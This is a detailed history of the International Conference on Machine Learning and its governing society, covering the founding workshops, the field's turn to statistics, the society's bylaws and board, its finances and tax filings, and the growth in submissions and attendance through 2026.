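# The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Machine Learning Society: A History

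## From a 1980 workshop to an annual conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly meeting where researchers present new work on machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs whose performance improves with data or experience. It is the oldest of the field's three leading conferences; the others are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A small non-profit, the International Machine Learning Society, has run ICML since 2003. The 2026 meeting, in Seoul, received more than 24,000 submissions.

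In most sciences, researchers present their work at a conference first and publish the finished paper later in a journal. Computer scientists treat the conference paper as the finished publication. Authors send ICML a full paper months before the meeting, other researchers review it, and the organisers publish the accepted papers in a volume called the proceedings. Colleagues cite that version, hiring committees count it, and many authors never write another version. Supporters of the custom usually cite speed, since a result can stop being new before a journal finishes reviewing it. The general chair is responsible for one year's conference as a whole, and the program chairs, who are also researchers, run the selection of papers.

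### Learning research before 1980

The founders of the series came from artificial intelligence (AI), at a time when most of the field had set learning aside. In his lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026), one of the three founders, traces this to a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers had worked on perceptrons, simple neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. At the end of the 1960s, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot represent even the "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and work on perceptrons largely stopped. Minsky's student Patrick Winston then took a different approach and wrote a program that learned symbolic descriptions from line drawings. From examples of arches and non-arches, it learned to define an arch as two blocks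 that do not touch and that together support a roof.

Pat Langley, another early member of the field, gave a less dramatic account in *On Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986). In his account, pattern recognition and AI grew into separate disciplines, and learning went with pattern recognition while AI concentrated on representing and using knowledge. The two accounts are compatible, and Langley's also helps to explain why interest in learning returned. AI programs of the period performed well only if they contained a great deal of knowledge about one subject, which people had to enter by hand. A general learning method might save years of labour on each application.

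By the late 1970s, machine learning had produced results. Mitchell's favourite is Meta-DENDRAL, a program that Bruce Buchanan developed at Stanford. It learned rules for predicting which bonds in a molecule break inside a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances from their fragments. From fewer than a dozen spectra from one class of steroids, it found rules that Buchanan's group published in a refereed chemistry journal. Mitchell was Buchanan's doctoral student and wrote a thesis using the same data. Its method, version spaces, tracks every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, so the program can detect when it has finished learning.

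### The workshop and the book

Mitchell says the first meeting came about because, by the end of the decade, there seemed to be enough work going on to justify one. He was an assistant professor at Rutgers, and Jaime Carbonell held the same position at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Ryszard Michalski, at the University of Illinois, was the most senior of the three. They held the workshop at Carnegie Mellon in July 1980, by invitation only, according to Mostow (1983), in *Report on Machine Learning Workshop [Abridged]*, a report by a researcher who attended.

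Tom Dietterich, who attended as Michalski's student, recalled more than four decades later that there were "probably thirty people in the room" and about as many unrelated talks. Dietterich presented a comparison of several learning algorithms after working through their steps by hand. John Anderson spoke about models of human cognition, and Mitchell about LEX, a program that learned to solve integrals.

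Dietterich and Mitchell both found Ross Quinlan's talk the most interesting. While Quinlan was on sabbatical at Stanford, Donald Michie gave a class there the problem of predicting wins in a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan sat in on the class and remembered decision trees from doctoral work under the psychologist Earl Hunt. A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature at a time and following the branch that matches each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Quinlan's program, ID3, built such trees from examples. It classified about 95 percent of the endgame positions correctly, and 100 percent a year later.

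The goal of 100 percent was in keeping with how the field thought about learning in 1980. Quinlan wanted to compress a complete table of chess positions into a small tree without losing any information. Dietterich recalls that researchers generally believed a learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. If a program found a different expression that fitted the training data equally well, they counted that as a failure. They had no settled practice of holding back data for testing, and Dietterich says machine learning then "was not a field of statistics."

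The three organisers turned the workshop into a 572-page book, *Machine Learning* (Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell, 1983), with Tioga Publishing Company as joint publisher. Mostow describes its contents as selected papers from the workshop. The organisers presented the book as the first available text on the subject. They listed the workshop among several signs of a revival, along with three consecutive issues of a journal on policy analysis and information systems in 1980 and a special issue of the SIGART newsletter, which served AI researchers, in 1981.

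Luc De Raedt, who co-edited the ICML 2005 proceedings, reproduced the full table of contents in his slides *A historical perspective on Machine Learning*. The sixteen chapters ranged widely. Herbert Simon asked why machines should learn at all. Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Simon described BACON, a program that rediscovered laws of nineteenth-century chemistry from data. Michalski and Robert Stepp grouped Spanish folk songs into a hierarchy. Quinlan's chapter on chess endgames came near the end, in a part on applied systems. After the last chapter, the editors added a bibliography of about forty pages and a glossary.

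### Monticello, Skytop, Irvine

The same three people organised the second workshop, held from June 21 to 23, 1983, at Allerton House, a University of Illinois manor near Monticello. It had 33 papers and two panel discussions. Several speakers presented ideas about reasoning by analogy, a topic that had lacked them in 1980. The workshop still felt like a gathering of a small group of friends. Doug Lenat won the puzzle contest, and his prize was a diseased soybean plant, a joke about the Illinois group's favourite test problem. Michalski, Amarel and colleagues (1986) published an edited transcript of one panel, on challenges for the 1980s, in the second volume of *Machine Learning*.

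Mostow mentioned tentative plans for another workshop at Rutgers in the summer of 1984, but the series had no meeting that year. The third workshop took place from June 24 to 26, 1985, at Skytop Lodge in Pennsylvania. *Machine Learning* (Mitchell, Carbonell and Michalski, 1986), a separate survey of current research, contains 77 short papers, most of them by workshop participants.

By then the field was becoming too large to meet in a lodge. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins (1986), in *News and Notes*, counted 75 submissions on learning to the main international AI conference of 1985, of which 31 were accepted, more than at any earlier meeting. In 1986 the field acquired its own journal, *Machine Learning*. Langley's founding editorial gave as one reason the existence of a community whose members read each other's papers and had met at "biennial summer workshops" since 1980, although the second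 workshop came three years after the first.

The fourth workshop, at the University of California, Irvine, from June 22 to 25, 1987, looked more like a modern conference. *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Machine Learning* (Langley, 1987) contains 39 chapters. Its library record credits Langley as "editor-program chair" and Caroline Ehrlich as administrative organiser, so one person chose the papers and another handled the arrangements. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was a sponsor and had agreed to the organisers' full request of $9,950.

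### The numbering and the name

ICML has met every year since the 1987 meeting in Irvine, though it is commonly said to have been annual since 1980. The International Machine Learning Society's *Previous ICML Conferences* lists the first four meetings in 1980, 1983, 1985 and 1987, and one meeting in each year after that. From 1987 on, a meeting's number is therefore its year minus 1983, which makes 2026 the forty-third. The latest volume, edited by Zhang, Dudik and colleagues (2026), is accordingly titled *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning*. An annual series that began in 1980 would have reached its forty-seventh meeting that year.

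For several years before 1993, the titles of the proceedings switched back and forth between "workshop" and "conference", according to *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)*, a page in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science. The change is usually dated to 1993, and the society labels every meeting through 1992 a workshop.

| Year | Number | Place | Word in the proceedings title |
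| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | 4th | Irvine | Workshop |
| 1988 | 5th | Ann Arbor | Conference |
| 1989 | 6th | Ithaca | Workshop |
| 1990 | 7th | Austin | Conference |
| 1991 | 8th | Evanston | Workshop |
| 1992 | 9th | Aberdeen | Workshop |
| 1993 | 10th | Amherst | Conference |

A volume first used the name "International Conference on Machine Learning" in 1988, and every volume since 1993 has used "conference". The alternation between those years suggests that each year's editors chose their own wording. The bibliography's short labels follow the usual date for the name change, with "ML" for meetings through 1992 and "ICML" from 1993.

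### From symbols to statistics

The subject matter was changing while the name settled. In the 1986 editorial, Langley wrote that machine learning shared AI's bias towards symbolic representations over numeric ones, though it did not exclude the latter. De Raedt, more bluntly, sees no role for neural networks in the years from 1980 to 1986. Researchers who worked on neural networks started their own conference in the same decade, now called NeurIPS.

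Quinlan's papers show how the change began within the symbolic camp. In the 1980 talk, Quinlan sought a decision tree that perfectly reproduced its data, a set of chess positions. At Monticello in 1983, Quinlan reported experiments with deliberate errors in some of the data. Each leaf now stored the proportion of positive examples that had reached it. One result was that a system that will face noisy data may do better if it is also trained on noisy data. By 1987, Quinlan was treating decision trees as a way to estimate probabilities, in a paper at Irvine titled "Decision trees as probabilistic classifiers", which Langley cites.

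Theoretical work moved the field in the same direction. In 1984 Leslie Valiant published a framework now called probably approximately correct learning. It assumes that training examples and later test cases come at random from the same source. The number of examples a learner needs then depends on how complex the possible hypotheses are and on how much error and how large a chance of failure are tolerable. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins noted in their report on the 1985 AI conference that Valiant's criterion required a program to find only a definition of a concept that handled the common cases, not the "right" one. This gave up the assumption that, by Dietterich's account, nearly everyone at the 1980 workshop had shared.

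The larger shift was the later integration of statistics and probability into the field, which Mitchell dates to the 1990s and early 2000s. The main example in the lecture is the Bayesian network, a graph in which each node stands for a variable, such as whether a person smokes, has an abnormal X-ray or has lung cancer, and the links stand for probabilistic dependencies. The graph defines a probability for every combination of values. Judea Pearl worked out how to represent such networks, and Daphne Koller was among the most active designers of algorithms for learning them from data.

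De Raedt puts more weight on the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes and others introduced between about 1992 and 1995. It separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, which is found by mathematical optimisation. The method performed very well and attracted people from physics and optimisation. In De Raedt's view, it also moved the field towards optimisation and linear algebra. An earlier cause, according to De Raedt, was that researchers in the late 1980s began to insist on systematic experiments with shared datasets. This made results comparable but favoured tasks that are easy to score, above all classification.

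Some of the people who had built the series regretted this. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, complained that research had narrowed to simple classification and reactive behaviour, and had become disconnected from AI's original goal of building complete intelligent agents. Dietterich was more cheerful in *Machine Learning Research*, a survey from the late 1990s, which described an "explosion" of work and listed first among its causes the coming together of the separate communities of symbolic learning, learning theory, neural networks and statistics. Both were describing much the same development, which brought new people and methods into the field but left less room for the questions about human thought and scientific discovery that had filled much of the 1983 book.

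The 28 topic categories that De Raedt lists for ICML 2005 give a rough idea of where this led. Probabilistic and graphical models, statistical models, kernel methods (which include support vector machines), decision trees, and neural networks each had a category. Scientific discovery and the cognitive aspects of learning still had one each.

### Who published the proceedings

The early workshops had no regular publisher. The 1983 book served as the proceedings of the first meeting, and the University of Illinois sold spare copies of the papers from the second for $27.88, including postage. Morgan Kaufmann, a commercial publisher then based in Los Altos, California, published the series from 1987 through 2002.

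After that the proceedings changed publisher often. dblp lists AAAI Press for 2003, the Association for Computing Machinery for 2004 to 2009, and Omnipress for 2010 to 2012. In 2013 ICML joined the Workshop and Conference Proceedings of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a series whose papers are free online. The series took its present name, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, in 2017 and kept its volume numbering. (dblp lists the 2024 and 2025 meetings under OpenReview, the website ICML uses to handle submissions.) The proceedings of the 2026 conference came out on September 29, 2026, as volume 306, with ten editors compared with one for the Irvine volume.

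### Back at Carnegie Mellon, 2006

In June 2006 the twenty-third conference returned to the campus where the series had started. About 500 researchers from 28 countries attended, according to *R.S. Michalski gives a banquet address* (2007), a notice from the Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory, which Michalski then led at George Mason University. ICML was already selective, accepting 32 percent of submissions in 2004 and 27 percent in 2005 by De Raedt's figures.

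All three founders took part in the banquet. The Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory's *Photos from ICML'06, AAAI Fellows Symposium and AAAI'06* records that Mitchell opened it, and that Michalski told the guests how the first workshop had come about and held up a copy of the 1983 book. Carbonell reviewed the field's changing directions. Carnegie Mellon used the occasion to announce a Department of Machine Learning, the first in the United States, with Mitchell as its head. The meeting had grown from roughly thirty people to 500 in twenty-six years, before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, transformed the field.

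## The International Machine Learning Society: who governs and pays for ICML

Until 2003 ICML had no organisation of its own. Each year's chairs passed the conference's money to the university of the next year's chairs, and the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* chose the hosts. In *Starting the International Machine Learning Society (IMLS)* (2001), a page on the University of Texas at Austin's website, the computer scientist Ray Mooney wrote that people at the journal's board meetings and the conference's business meetings had seen the need for a non-profit society for almost a decade.

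A conference that moves every year must commit money before most people have registered. The slides for the business meeting of ICML (2003) compared university venues with hotels, using an Omni as the example. The hotel required payment in advance, cancellation insurance, liability insurance and a separate company to handle registration. Audio-visual equipment cost $20,000 and each coffee break about $5,000, for a meeting of about 400 people. A university that hosts ICML once has little reason to take on these risks for the next host, and a committee that dissolves after a year cannot hold a reserve. A permanent corporation can sign the contracts, buy the insurance and save surpluses to cover losses in other years.

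Mooney also wanted the conference to be more democratic. The journal's editorial board decided where ICML was held and who ran it, but researchers at large did not elect the board. The launch of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a free competitor that Dietterich had helped to found in 2000, threatened to make the older journal's board even less representative.

### The founding election

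Researchers at the 2001 business meeting in Williamstown, Massachusetts, agreed to elect ten colleagues to set up the society. Anyone who had attended ICML or its European counterpart, ECML, in the previous five years could vote. The organisers received 205 nominations, according to the nomination form, *Nominate for the Board of the International Machine Learning Society* (2001). The ballot, *Vote for the Board of the International Machine Learning Society* (2001), listed 57 names, and each voter could choose ten. The candidates included Dietterich, Michalski, Langley and De Raedt.

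Mooney's plan left most of the constitutional questions to the winners, including whether the society should be independent or join a larger body such as the Association for Computing Machinery. They chose independence, and in 2003 the society became a New Jersey non-profit corporation with an office in Princeton. Dietterich was its founding president, according to *Thomas G. Dietterich*, a short research biography from Oregon State University. He also had the title "Banker" on the organising committee of the 2003 conference.

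### The original bylaws

The International Machine Learning Society's original bylaws gave control of the corporation to a board of trustees. The board started with three trustees, the minimum, and could enlarge itself by resolution. The bylaws staggered elections by splitting the trustees into three equal classes. Class A served an initial term of three years, Class B two and Class C one. Every later term lasted three years, so a third of the seats came up for election each year.

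The first board, named in the certificate of incorporation, chose the initial trustees. After that, the society's members elected the trustees at an annual meeting, where they could vote by proxy. The candidates with the most votes won, even without a majority. A quorum was more than half of all members, a demanding rule for a society with members on several continents.

The sitting trustees still had a good deal of control. The bylaws gave them the right to nominate candidates and did not mention nominations by ordinary members. If a trustee resigned or the board created a new seat, the trustees could fill the vacancy themselves for the rest of the term. They could also amend the bylaws without a vote of the members. An amendment needed a written proposal and a simple majority of the trustees present.

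The trustees also chose the officers: a president, a president-elect, a secretary and a treasurer. The president served three years, signed the society's contracts and appointed its committees. The president-elect took office at the start of the president's last full year. The other officers served one year at a time. A majority of the trustees could remove any officer for incompetence, inattention or unbecoming conduct. The society's online copy ends with a second version of the article on officers, headed "Additions in bold", so some of these rules probably date from after 2003.

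### Who can vote

The right to vote later came to depend on taking part in ICML. According to a help page for election software on the website of ECCV, a computer vision conference, ICML's bylaws let everyone active in ICML in the last six years vote and nominate. The original bylaws had not mentioned a right for ordinary participants to nominate.

Fewer people may be included in practice than the rule allows. According to the help page, administrators should invite nominations by exporting a list of people who have served as area chairs or senior area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviewers, and adding the current board by hand. Those roles may be only a sample setting, but if ICML used the same list for voting, most authors and reviewers would be unable to vote. The software hides individual votes from everyone except its developers. It also stores each voter's order of preference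 even when it isn't used in the count, so the organisers can check afterwards whether a ranked count would have changed the result.

### The 2017 revision

In 2017 Andrew McCallum, then the society's president, led a rewrite of its bylaws. John Langford, a Microsoft researcher who had been general chair in 2016, invited comments in a blog post, *ICML is changing its constitution*. He wrote that most of the changes were meant to define roles and committees better. The International Machine Learning Society (2017) then posted the new version as "Late 2017 Bylaws".

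Langford thought the most important part of the bylaws was the at-large election of board members, in which the whole electorate votes for each seat. The revision kept this rule. He said little about why it mattered in his post, which received two replies, and he expected most people to have no interest in such details. The original rules suggest a reason. The trustees chose the officers, filled vacancies and amended the bylaws, so researchers outside the board could change who ran ICML only by voting for trustees.

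### The board of 2018

In March 2018 Langford published a list of the 21 board members with the reason each had a seat. Thirteen had been elected, seven had seats as chairs of a past or upcoming conference, and one had a seat as past president.

| Reason for the seat | Number | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elected | 7 | Brunskill, Cortes, Joachims, Larochelle, Pineau (president), Schölkopf, Wallach |
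| Elected, and also a conference chair | 6 | Bach, Balcan, Krause, Salakhutdinov, Weinberger, Xing |
| Conference chair only | 7 | Blei, Chaudhuri, Dy (secretary), Jebara, Langford (president-elect), Precup, Teh |
| Past president | 1 | McCallum |

The official list from ICML (2018) also marks Kamalika Chaudhuri as elected, which would make fourteen. The 2020 list drops that label, so thirteen is probably right.

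This mix helped continuity. The board included every general chair from 2016 to 2021 and two program chairs for each year from 2016 to 2019, so someone planning the 2021 meeting could ask the people who had run the previous two what had gone wrong.

Reserving board seats for chairs, which the original bylaws did not do, was less good for accountability. If the board still chose the chairs, as it had in 2001, then it was indirectly choosing a third of its own members. A chair could also become president without winning a board election, since Langford was the next president and neither list marks Langford as elected. Elected members did hold a majority, though, and voters could have changed the board fairly quickly. The list for ICML (2020) shows a board of 20, with six members elected in 2018 and six in 2019. In practice, voters mostly kept existing members, and four of the six people elected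 each time were already on the board.

### Presidents, and the board in 2026

After Dietterich, the society's presidents included William Cohen and McCallum. An undated society contact page names Cohen as president. Mooney probably served too, since the 2018 board page lists Mooney, Dietterich and Cohen as emeritus members, and McCallum and Joelle Pineau became emeritus members after their presidencies. Pineau was president in 2018 and, according to ICML (2019), in 2019. Langford was president by 2020 and Francis Bach by 2022, with Kilian Weinberger as president-elect.

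These dates fit a presidential term of about two years better than the three-year term in the original bylaws. Langford also described president-elect as a two-year position "with little responsibility", whereas the old rules made it one year. If the pattern continued, Weinberger became president around 2024.

The full list for ICML (2022) has 22 members, six of whom are still labeled as elected in 2018, although a three-year term would have ended in 2021. The labels may be out of date, because the same page calls Langford president a few lines below a heading that names Bach as president.

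The public record since then is thinner. At one point, ICML's official board page (ICML, 2025) carried only a notice that the members would appear soon. In *ICML 2025 Just Announces Its New Board Members*, a post on a peer-review forum, Joanne (2025) named five winners of that year's election: Zhouchen Lin of Peking University, Junchi Yan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, Masashi Sugiyama of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, who was already a member. With three-year terms, all five would be on the board in 2026. If chairs still receive seats, so would Tong Zhang, the general chair of the 2026 conference, and that year's program chairs.

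### What the board decides and what the chairs decide

The International Machine Learning Society describes its main activity as coordinating ICML, and it leaves most of the work of running each conference to that year's chairs. This division of work dates from the first call for hosts under the new system, Mooney (2001), *Machine Learning Conf. 2003, Call for Proposals, deadline Nov 15, 2001*. Under that call, the society's board would choose among the proposals, and the winning group would have "full authority and responsibility for producing the conference."

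The permanent organisation handles commitments that last longer than one year's committee. In 2001 ICML was rotating between eastern North America, western North America and the rest of the world, and Mooney left the new board to decide whether to keep that pattern. ICML's *Future Meetings* lists South America for 2027 and the eastern United States for 2028.

The chairs set the rules for choosing papers. The program chairs announced the changes to reviewing for 2026, and the integrity chairs, Su and Su, explained another new policy in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by a new group made up of Huang, Mairal and colleagues, covers the next meeting, in Rio de Janeiro. Reviewing policy can therefore change every year without a board election.

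Board members get involved when one year's chairs lack the information or the standing to act alone. As program chair in 2012, Langford saw a "panic-inducing" number of unfinished reviews. When he was president-elect, he planned a record of reviewers' reliability that later program chairs could consult. It would count the reviews each person had finished and those left undone at the deadline, excluding papers assigned late or handed back early. It would not identify the papers, so an author who later became a program chair could not use it to find out who had reviewed what. In December 2025, after an attack on OpenReview, the board and the 2026 organisers jointly issued *To Our Reviewers*, a statement against harassment and misuse of information.

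Some of the continuity comes from paid staff. Mary Ellen Perry was the society's executive director around 2017, according to its *IMLS Board*. She is on ICML's 2026 organising committee, in the conference production team, and is now with a company called Eventhosts.

### Two entries in the tax records

US tax records contain two entries for ICML, with no explanation in either of how the two are related. Both list the name "International Conference on Machine Learning", an address in the San Diego area and 2018 as the year of formation, although the society dates from 2003.

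Tax number 20-0158429 probably belongs to the original society. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, links it to machinelearning.org, the society's old web address, and marks it "Terminated". The other number, 82-3511606, belongs to a California corporation that also uses the name "IMLS West Coast Org". 501c3lookup's *International Conference on Machine Learning IMLS West Coast Org* lists the corporation in care of John Langford, which ties it to ICML's board.

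The accounts suggest that one organisation replaced the other rather than running alongside it. 990finder's *International Conference on Machine Learning* lists 2018 revenue of $4,261,207 and expenses of $2,867,303 under the old number. Siviq's *International Conference on Machine Learning*, which reproduces the data fields of the 2024 return, lists the same 2018 totals under the new number. Net assets at the end of 2018 also equal that year's surplus to the dollar, as they would for a corporation that started the year with nothing.

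A filing mistake could also explain why the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked the California corporation's tax exemption as of May 15, 2020, and later reinstated it from the same date. The IRS automatically revokes an organisation's exemption when it files no return for three years running. If ICML filed its early returns under the old number, the new corporation would have appeared not to be filing. However, none of the entries records a merger or a transfer of assets, so the succession remains an inference.

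The lists of officers are also puzzling. The 2018 return lists people from ICML's own board, with Pineau as president and Eric Xing as treasurer. The 2024 return lists Terrence Sejnowski as president, Michael Mozer as secretary and Marian Stewart Bartlett as treasurer, none of whom is on ICML's board lists for 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2022. Sejnowski is the long-time president of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, and he works at the Salk Institute, whose La Jolla address appears in the old entry. The two conferences seem to share administrators, and the 2024 return is weak evidence about who governs ICML. Its other answers on governance are also unreliable. It lists 9,000 independent members on a board of 21, and the answer is "no" to whether anyone outside the board elects board members and "yes" to a question about credit counselling.

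### Fees, sponsors and reserves

Most of ICML's revenue comes from registration fees, which made up 71 percent of the total in 2018 and 68 percent in 2024. Most of the rest came from contributions, which appear to include sponsorship. The table combines 990finder's breakdown for 2018 with Siviq's figures for later years, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Fees | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
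| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 3.04 | 1.22 | 4.26 | 2.87 | 1.39 |
| 2019 | – | – | 4.68 | 4.19 | 1.88 |
| 2020 | 0.57 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 0.58 | 4.68 |
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 4.74 |
| 2022 | 1.77 | 1.31 | 3.15 | 3.57 | 4.30 |
| 2023 | 4.37 | 1.33 | 6.13 | 3.68 | 6.17 |
| 2024 | 5.03 | 2.04 | 7.39 | 5.72 | 7.89 |

The pandemic helped build the reserve. When the conference went online in 2020, fee income fell sharply, but contributions came to $2.69 million and costs fell to $0.58 million. The surplus of $2.67 million was the largest of the seven years and more than covered the only deficit, about $416,000 in 2022, when ICML returned to a physical venue.

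ICML spent $5.72 million in 2024, including $3.80 million on conferences and meetings, $890,000 on information technology, and $177,000 on bank and credit-card charges. The corporation reported no employees and paid its officers nothing, but it spent $476,000 on contract services.

The public returns omit contributors' names, but ICML publishes a list of its sponsors. The top tier, Diamond, includes Citadel, Jump Trading and Susquehanna, financial firms that use quantitative research to trade.

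At the end of 2024, ICML's net assets would have covered about sixteen months of spending at that year's rate, up from about six months in 2018. The NeurIPS foundation had a larger reserve, with assets of $17.5 million against yearly expenses of $7.97 million, according to ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*. ICML's Seoul meeting opened in July 2026 with 20,456 people attending in person, according to ICML (2026), more than twice the 2024 total, so its fee income has probably risen a good deal since 2024.

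## Growth in papers and attendance in the deep learning era

Submissions to ICML were flat when deep learning arrived. The conference received between 583 and 595 each year from 2008 to 2011, according to MyHuiban, a conference directory that its users compile. The number rose to 890 in 2012 and 1,037 in 2015. It reached 12,107 in 2025, the first total above ten thousand, and nearly doubled in 2026.

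The table covers the main track, which takes ordinary research papers. The figures up to 2022 come from MyHuiban. The submission totals for 2023 and 2026 come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ICML's reviewers used large language models (LLMs). The 2024 figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
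| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26.0% |
| 2017 | 1,676 | 434 | 25.9% |
| 2019 | 3,424 | 773 | 22.6% |
| 2020 | 4,990 | 1,088 | 21.8% |
| 2022 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 21.9% |
| 2023 | 6,538 | 1,828 | 28.0% |
| 2024 | 9,653 | 2,609 | 27.0% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% |

From 2015 to 2025, submissions grew by an average of about 28 percent a year, enough to double in a little under three years. They almost tripled between 2017 and 2020, rose only 13 percent over the next two years, and then grew faster again. In 2026 they grew by 98 percent, or 11,811 papers, which was more than the total increase over the previous ten years.

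ICML's acceptance rate stayed between 21 and 28 percent, so the number of accepted papers grew about as fast as the number submitted. The rate changed most in 2023, when submissions rose by 16 percent and acceptances by 48 percent.

ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports just over 2,600 main-track papers accepted in 2024, a rate of 27.5 percent. Some lists give 2,944, which would make the rate 30.5 percent, but this seems to count some papers twice. Paper Copilot adds 191 "spotlight" papers and 144 talks to 2,609 posters, but the 2,609 probably include them already, since that number is close to the official total.

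### Three totals for 2026

Published totals for 2026 differ because they count different things. Just after the January deadline, ICML announced 24,371 submissions. It posted such numbers only on social media, according to Kamath, Gorman and Emerson (2026) in *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*, so the figure circulated without a breakdown. Kim and colleagues, who include all four of that year's program chairs, give a final total of 24,661, made up of 23,918 main-track papers and 743 in the position track, which is for arguments about what the field should do.

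The deadline figure falls between the final main-track count and the combined count. It may be the main-track count before about 450 incomplete or withdrawn papers were removed, but that is a guess. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confusingly labels all 24,661 papers "main conference track". Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a fourth number, 26,600, in *Rejoinder*, an article on ICML's experiments with peer review. No other count is close to it, and it could be a mistake for the acceptance rate of 26.6 percent.

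The right figure for comparisons with earlier years is 23,918 submissions, with 6,352 acceptances. The combined total of 24,661, with 6,552 acceptances, better describes the conference's workload. The deadline figure is now useful only for explaining news reports from January.

### Attendance and the online years

About 500 people came to Pittsburgh in 2006. ICML's fact sheets give attendance from 2017 on.

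| Year | Place | In person | Online | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Sydney | 2,429 | – | 2,429 |
| 2018 | Stockholm | 5,019 | – | 5,019 |
| 2019 | Long Beach | 6,483 | – | 6,483 |
| 2020 | Online | – | 10,806 | 10,806 |
| 2021 | Online | – | 8,863 | 8,863 |
| 2022 | Baltimore | 4,893 | 2,210 | 7,103 |
| 2023 | Honolulu | 6,872 | 1,049 | 7,921 |
| 2024 | Vienna | not given | not given | 9,095 |
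| 2025 | Vancouver | over 95% | under 5% | over 8,000 |
| 2026 | Seoul | 20,456 | 2,333 | 22,789 |

ICML had planned to meet in Vienna in 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. Attendance rose by two thirds. Nobody had to travel or get a visa, and the society's fee income works out at about $50 per participant, compared with about $600 in 2018. A second online meeting in 2021 drew fewer people, although submissions had grown.

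In-person meetings resumed in Baltimore in 2022, with an online option. Almost a third of participants attended online that year, but only 13 percent did in 2023 and fewer than 5 percent in 2025. Most participants chose to travel, presumably because they wanted to meet other researchers and employers as much as to hear the talks.

In May 2026 the organisers of the Seoul conference capped in-person registration slightly below the legal capacity of the COEX convention centre, as ICML (2026) explained in *ICML 2026 Registration Update*. They reserved places for authors of accepted papers, sponsors and workshop organisers, and warned that the wireless network would probably fail in crowded areas. General registration sold out before the conference for the first time in ICML's history. The figures in the table are from the opening day, July 6, and may change slightly.

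Even so, most authors did not attend. The 2026 submissions had 76,159 authors, more than three times the number of participants. ICML had also stopped requiring authors to attend. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, an accepted paper could appear in the proceedings without a poster or talk, but it still needed at least one online registration.

### Why submissions grew

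Deep learning is the obvious explanation for ICML's growth in the decade after 2015, though the dates fit only loosely. Submissions jumped to 890 in early 2012, months before a deep neural network won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to change methods. Over the next three years, submissions grew by only about 5 percent a year. Growth surged only once the methods had spread and a new generation of students had trained in them.

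The whole field grew too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences, including ICML, in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true increase was a little less than tenfold.) ICML's own acceptances rose by a similar amount, almost tenfold from 2015 to 2024, so the main cause can't have been something peculiar to ICML, such as its choice of cities or its reviewing rules.

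Deep learning also brought in people from neighbouring subjects. When researchers in language, vision and speech began to use the same kinds of neural network, general machine learning conferences became a natural place for their work. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The share of their papers published at general machine learning conferences such as ICML rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2025. Jurgens attributes this more to changing publishing habits than to changes in what these researchers study.

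Authors may have changed their habits partly because of what a paper can do for their careers. Jurgens matched similar papers and estimated that a language paper gets 75 to 118 percent more citations at a general machine learning conference than at a language conference. The estimate is probably somewhat high, since authors may send their best work to the general conferences and matching on measurable features can't fully correct for that, but authors can act on the belief without a precise estimate. Su and Su point to another incentive. Review scores are noisy, so authors can submit more borderline papers and hope that some get accepted by luck.

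Company hiring makes an accepted paper more valuable. Chinese technology firms used the 2026 meeting in Seoul to recruit, according to Leiphone's *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026), a report from the conference floor. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi all held dinners on the evening of July 8, Kuaishou planned one on a river cruise, and Ant Group took over a café near the venue. Leiphone also reports that firms now commonly screen candidates by whether they have an accepted paper, which gives students who want these jobs a reason to submit.

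The companies' own research explains less of the growth. Alibaba had more than 170 papers at ICML 2026 and Tencent more than 50, by Leiphone's count, and Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists over 130. Together they had about 350 papers, roughly one in nineteen of those accepted. Even if all three companies had published nothing in 2025, their papers would account for only about a ninth of the increase in 2026. These counts leave out many other firms, but the increase is too large for a few big laboratories to have caused it.

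AI tools, unlike these causes, changed abruptly between January 2025 and January 2026. The 2026 program chairs complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers that vary one theme, and said generative AI had made the problem worse. Su and colleagues also attribute part of the growth to AI, which they say substantially speeds up research. The organisers of ICLR, however, write in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a real part in research, but that people can now produce something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims.

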